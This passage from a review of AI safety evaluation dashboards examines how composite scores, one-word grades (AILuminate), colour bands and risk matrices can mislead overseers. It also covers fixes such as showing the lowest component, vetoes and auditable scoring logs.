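A model that would agree to help with an attack is more dangerous if it is good at it. The Systemic Risk Index therefore has a slider that lets readers include capability in the score:

$$\text{score}(w)=s^{\,1-w}\,(100-c)^{w}$$

Here $s$ is the safety score, $c$ is a capability score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and $w$ is the slider's position between 0 and 1. Take a capable, cautious model with $s=80$ and $c=60$, and a weaker, less cautious one with $s=60$ and $c=20$. At $w=0$, the capable model leads 80 to 60. The order reverses at about $w=0.29$, and at $w=0.5$ the capable model trails 57 to 69. At $w=1$, the models' behavior has no influence.

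The right slider position depends on how much the reader thinks capability adds to the danger, so no test result can determine it. VERA leaves capability out of its composite. A slider makes the assumption about capability visible, but it also lets anyone quoting a score choose the setting that suits them, so a quoted score needs to include its value of $w$.

### What people think they understand

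Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard and then rate 13 statements on a five-point scale. Twenty chose 4 or 5 for "I understand what the displayed score represents," but only ten did for a statement about understanding what it does not represent.

The researchers acknowledge that nobody checked whether those 20 people were right. Someone who wrongly believes that a B+ means "safe to release" could agree with the first statement as readily as someone who has read the methods. In the VERA study, people rated the ease of launching an evaluation on their own at an average of 4.11 out of 5, but only five of the nine who tried had managed it. The lower figure in the survey is somewhat more informative, because people have less reason to claim confusion they don't feel.

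*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) also relies on ratings from nine experts, who rated a dashboard of safety tests for AI therapists as highly usable. One expert doubted tests in which AI systems talk to each other, but changed their mind after hearing how the researchers had validated these tests. The experts agreed that the dashboard should display this validation. Their high ratings don't show that they could use the dashboard to spot an unsafe model.

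A better survey would include questions with correct answers, such as how many benchmarks support the loss-of-control grade. It could also include a decision about whether to approve a model with a known flaw, to measure how many people notice the flaw.

### AILuminate's one-word grades

MLCommons, an industry association, goes furthest in simplifying results. Its AILuminate benchmark tests chatbots on 12 hazards and gives each system a one-word grade. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains that the grade is meant to help nontechnical people make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a system.

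| Grade | Share of responses that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

The reference rate is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. If that rate is 2%, a system with 2% violations is "Good". If better open models later lower the reference to 1%, the same system becomes "Fair" without having changed. The grade therefore shows how a system compares with others, and an overseer who needs its violation rate has to look it up.

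MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists 15 older systems and grades four "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Both "Fair" systems, from the French company Mistral, rose to "Good" when a filter checked their output. Someone who deploys either model without the filter can't rely on the better grade.

The grades also cover only users with little or moderate expertise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models got "Good" or "Very Good" under standard use, but every model tested did worse against prompts designed to break its safeguards. Errors by the software that judges the responses can also leave more than one grade plausible for a system.

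Llama 3.1 8B appears on all three dashboards, in slightly different versions:

| Dashboard | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|
| AILuminate | Good |
| VERA | 66.4, orange |
| Systemic Risk Index, average | 72.4, in the B band |
| Systemic Risk Index, worst case | 35.8, in the D+ band |

The dashboards use different tests, so these results don't contradict one another. But overseers who each saw only one dashboard could form very different impressions.

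Ghosh and colleagues list ways the presentation of a grade can mislead. Readers may skip the disclaimers, misread the graphics, misunderstand what the benchmark covers, or be unable to connect a score with how the system will behave. People from different cultures or professions may interpret the same grade differently, and a grade shown without its uncertainty can look more exact than it is. AILuminate displays its scope and uncertainty, but not the score that random responses would get.

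In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) used an expanded list to rate 26 benchmarks. Only AILuminate got credit for studying how potential users read its results. However, several of the raters had worked on AILuminate, and the credit is for doing such studies, regardless of what they found.

### Choosing what to show

The simplest protection against a misleading average is to print the lowest component next to it. McGregor and colleagues do this in their ratings of language tests. WinoGrande has a higher average than BigBenchHard, 51 to 43, but its lowest component is 4, compared with 24 for BigBenchHard. On VERA's gauge, the same approach would have put Llama's 0.375 for cyber resilience next to its 66.4. These figures show how an average can hide a low component, but none of these studies tested whether readers would use the extra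 number.

A stricter option is a veto, which stops good scores from compensating for a dangerous one. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports eight separate dimensions on a scale from 0 to 4, and gives a system 0 for safety if it takes unsafe actions in at least 20% of cases. If VERA capped its gauge whenever a requirement fell below 0.40, three of its four models would drop out of the orange band. However, the result of a veto depends heavily on the threshold. Llama's cyber resilience has a confidence interval of 0.355 to 0.395, so it fails at 0.40 but would pass at 0.35.

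Colors raise a similar problem with thresholds. *Color and Risk Evaluation* discusses research by Proto, Recchia and co-workers, who found preliminary evidence that people value a reduction in risk more when it crosses a color boundary. If this applies to VERA, an improvement from 69 to 71 could impress a reviewer more than one from 45 to 65. VERA also distinguishes its bands by color alone, which makes them hard for people with color blindness to tell apart. A printed number and label would help with both problems.

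Familiar displays need testing as well. Many organizations use risk matrices, grids that plot how likely each risk is against how bad it would be. In two experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, found that the grids were not always better than plain text. With a redesigned grid whose cells grow with the risk, people still got only 11 of 18 questions right, according to the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*

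The VERA study gives some support for doing routine classification for the reader while keeping a plain list of benchmarks one click away. Users may also need that list for their own purposes. In interviews with eight computer scientists, *The Trust Paradox* (2026) found that overall leaderboard scores hid the differences between subjects that these researchers cared about.

Access to individual results also lets outsiders find mistakes in the scoring. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of a robot safety leaderboard, found a scoring program that reported higher risk as robots succeeded at more tasks. The audit recommends that leaderboards record which version of the program produced each score and keep a log of every test run. Anyone could then use a corrected program to recalculate the scores without running the robots again.
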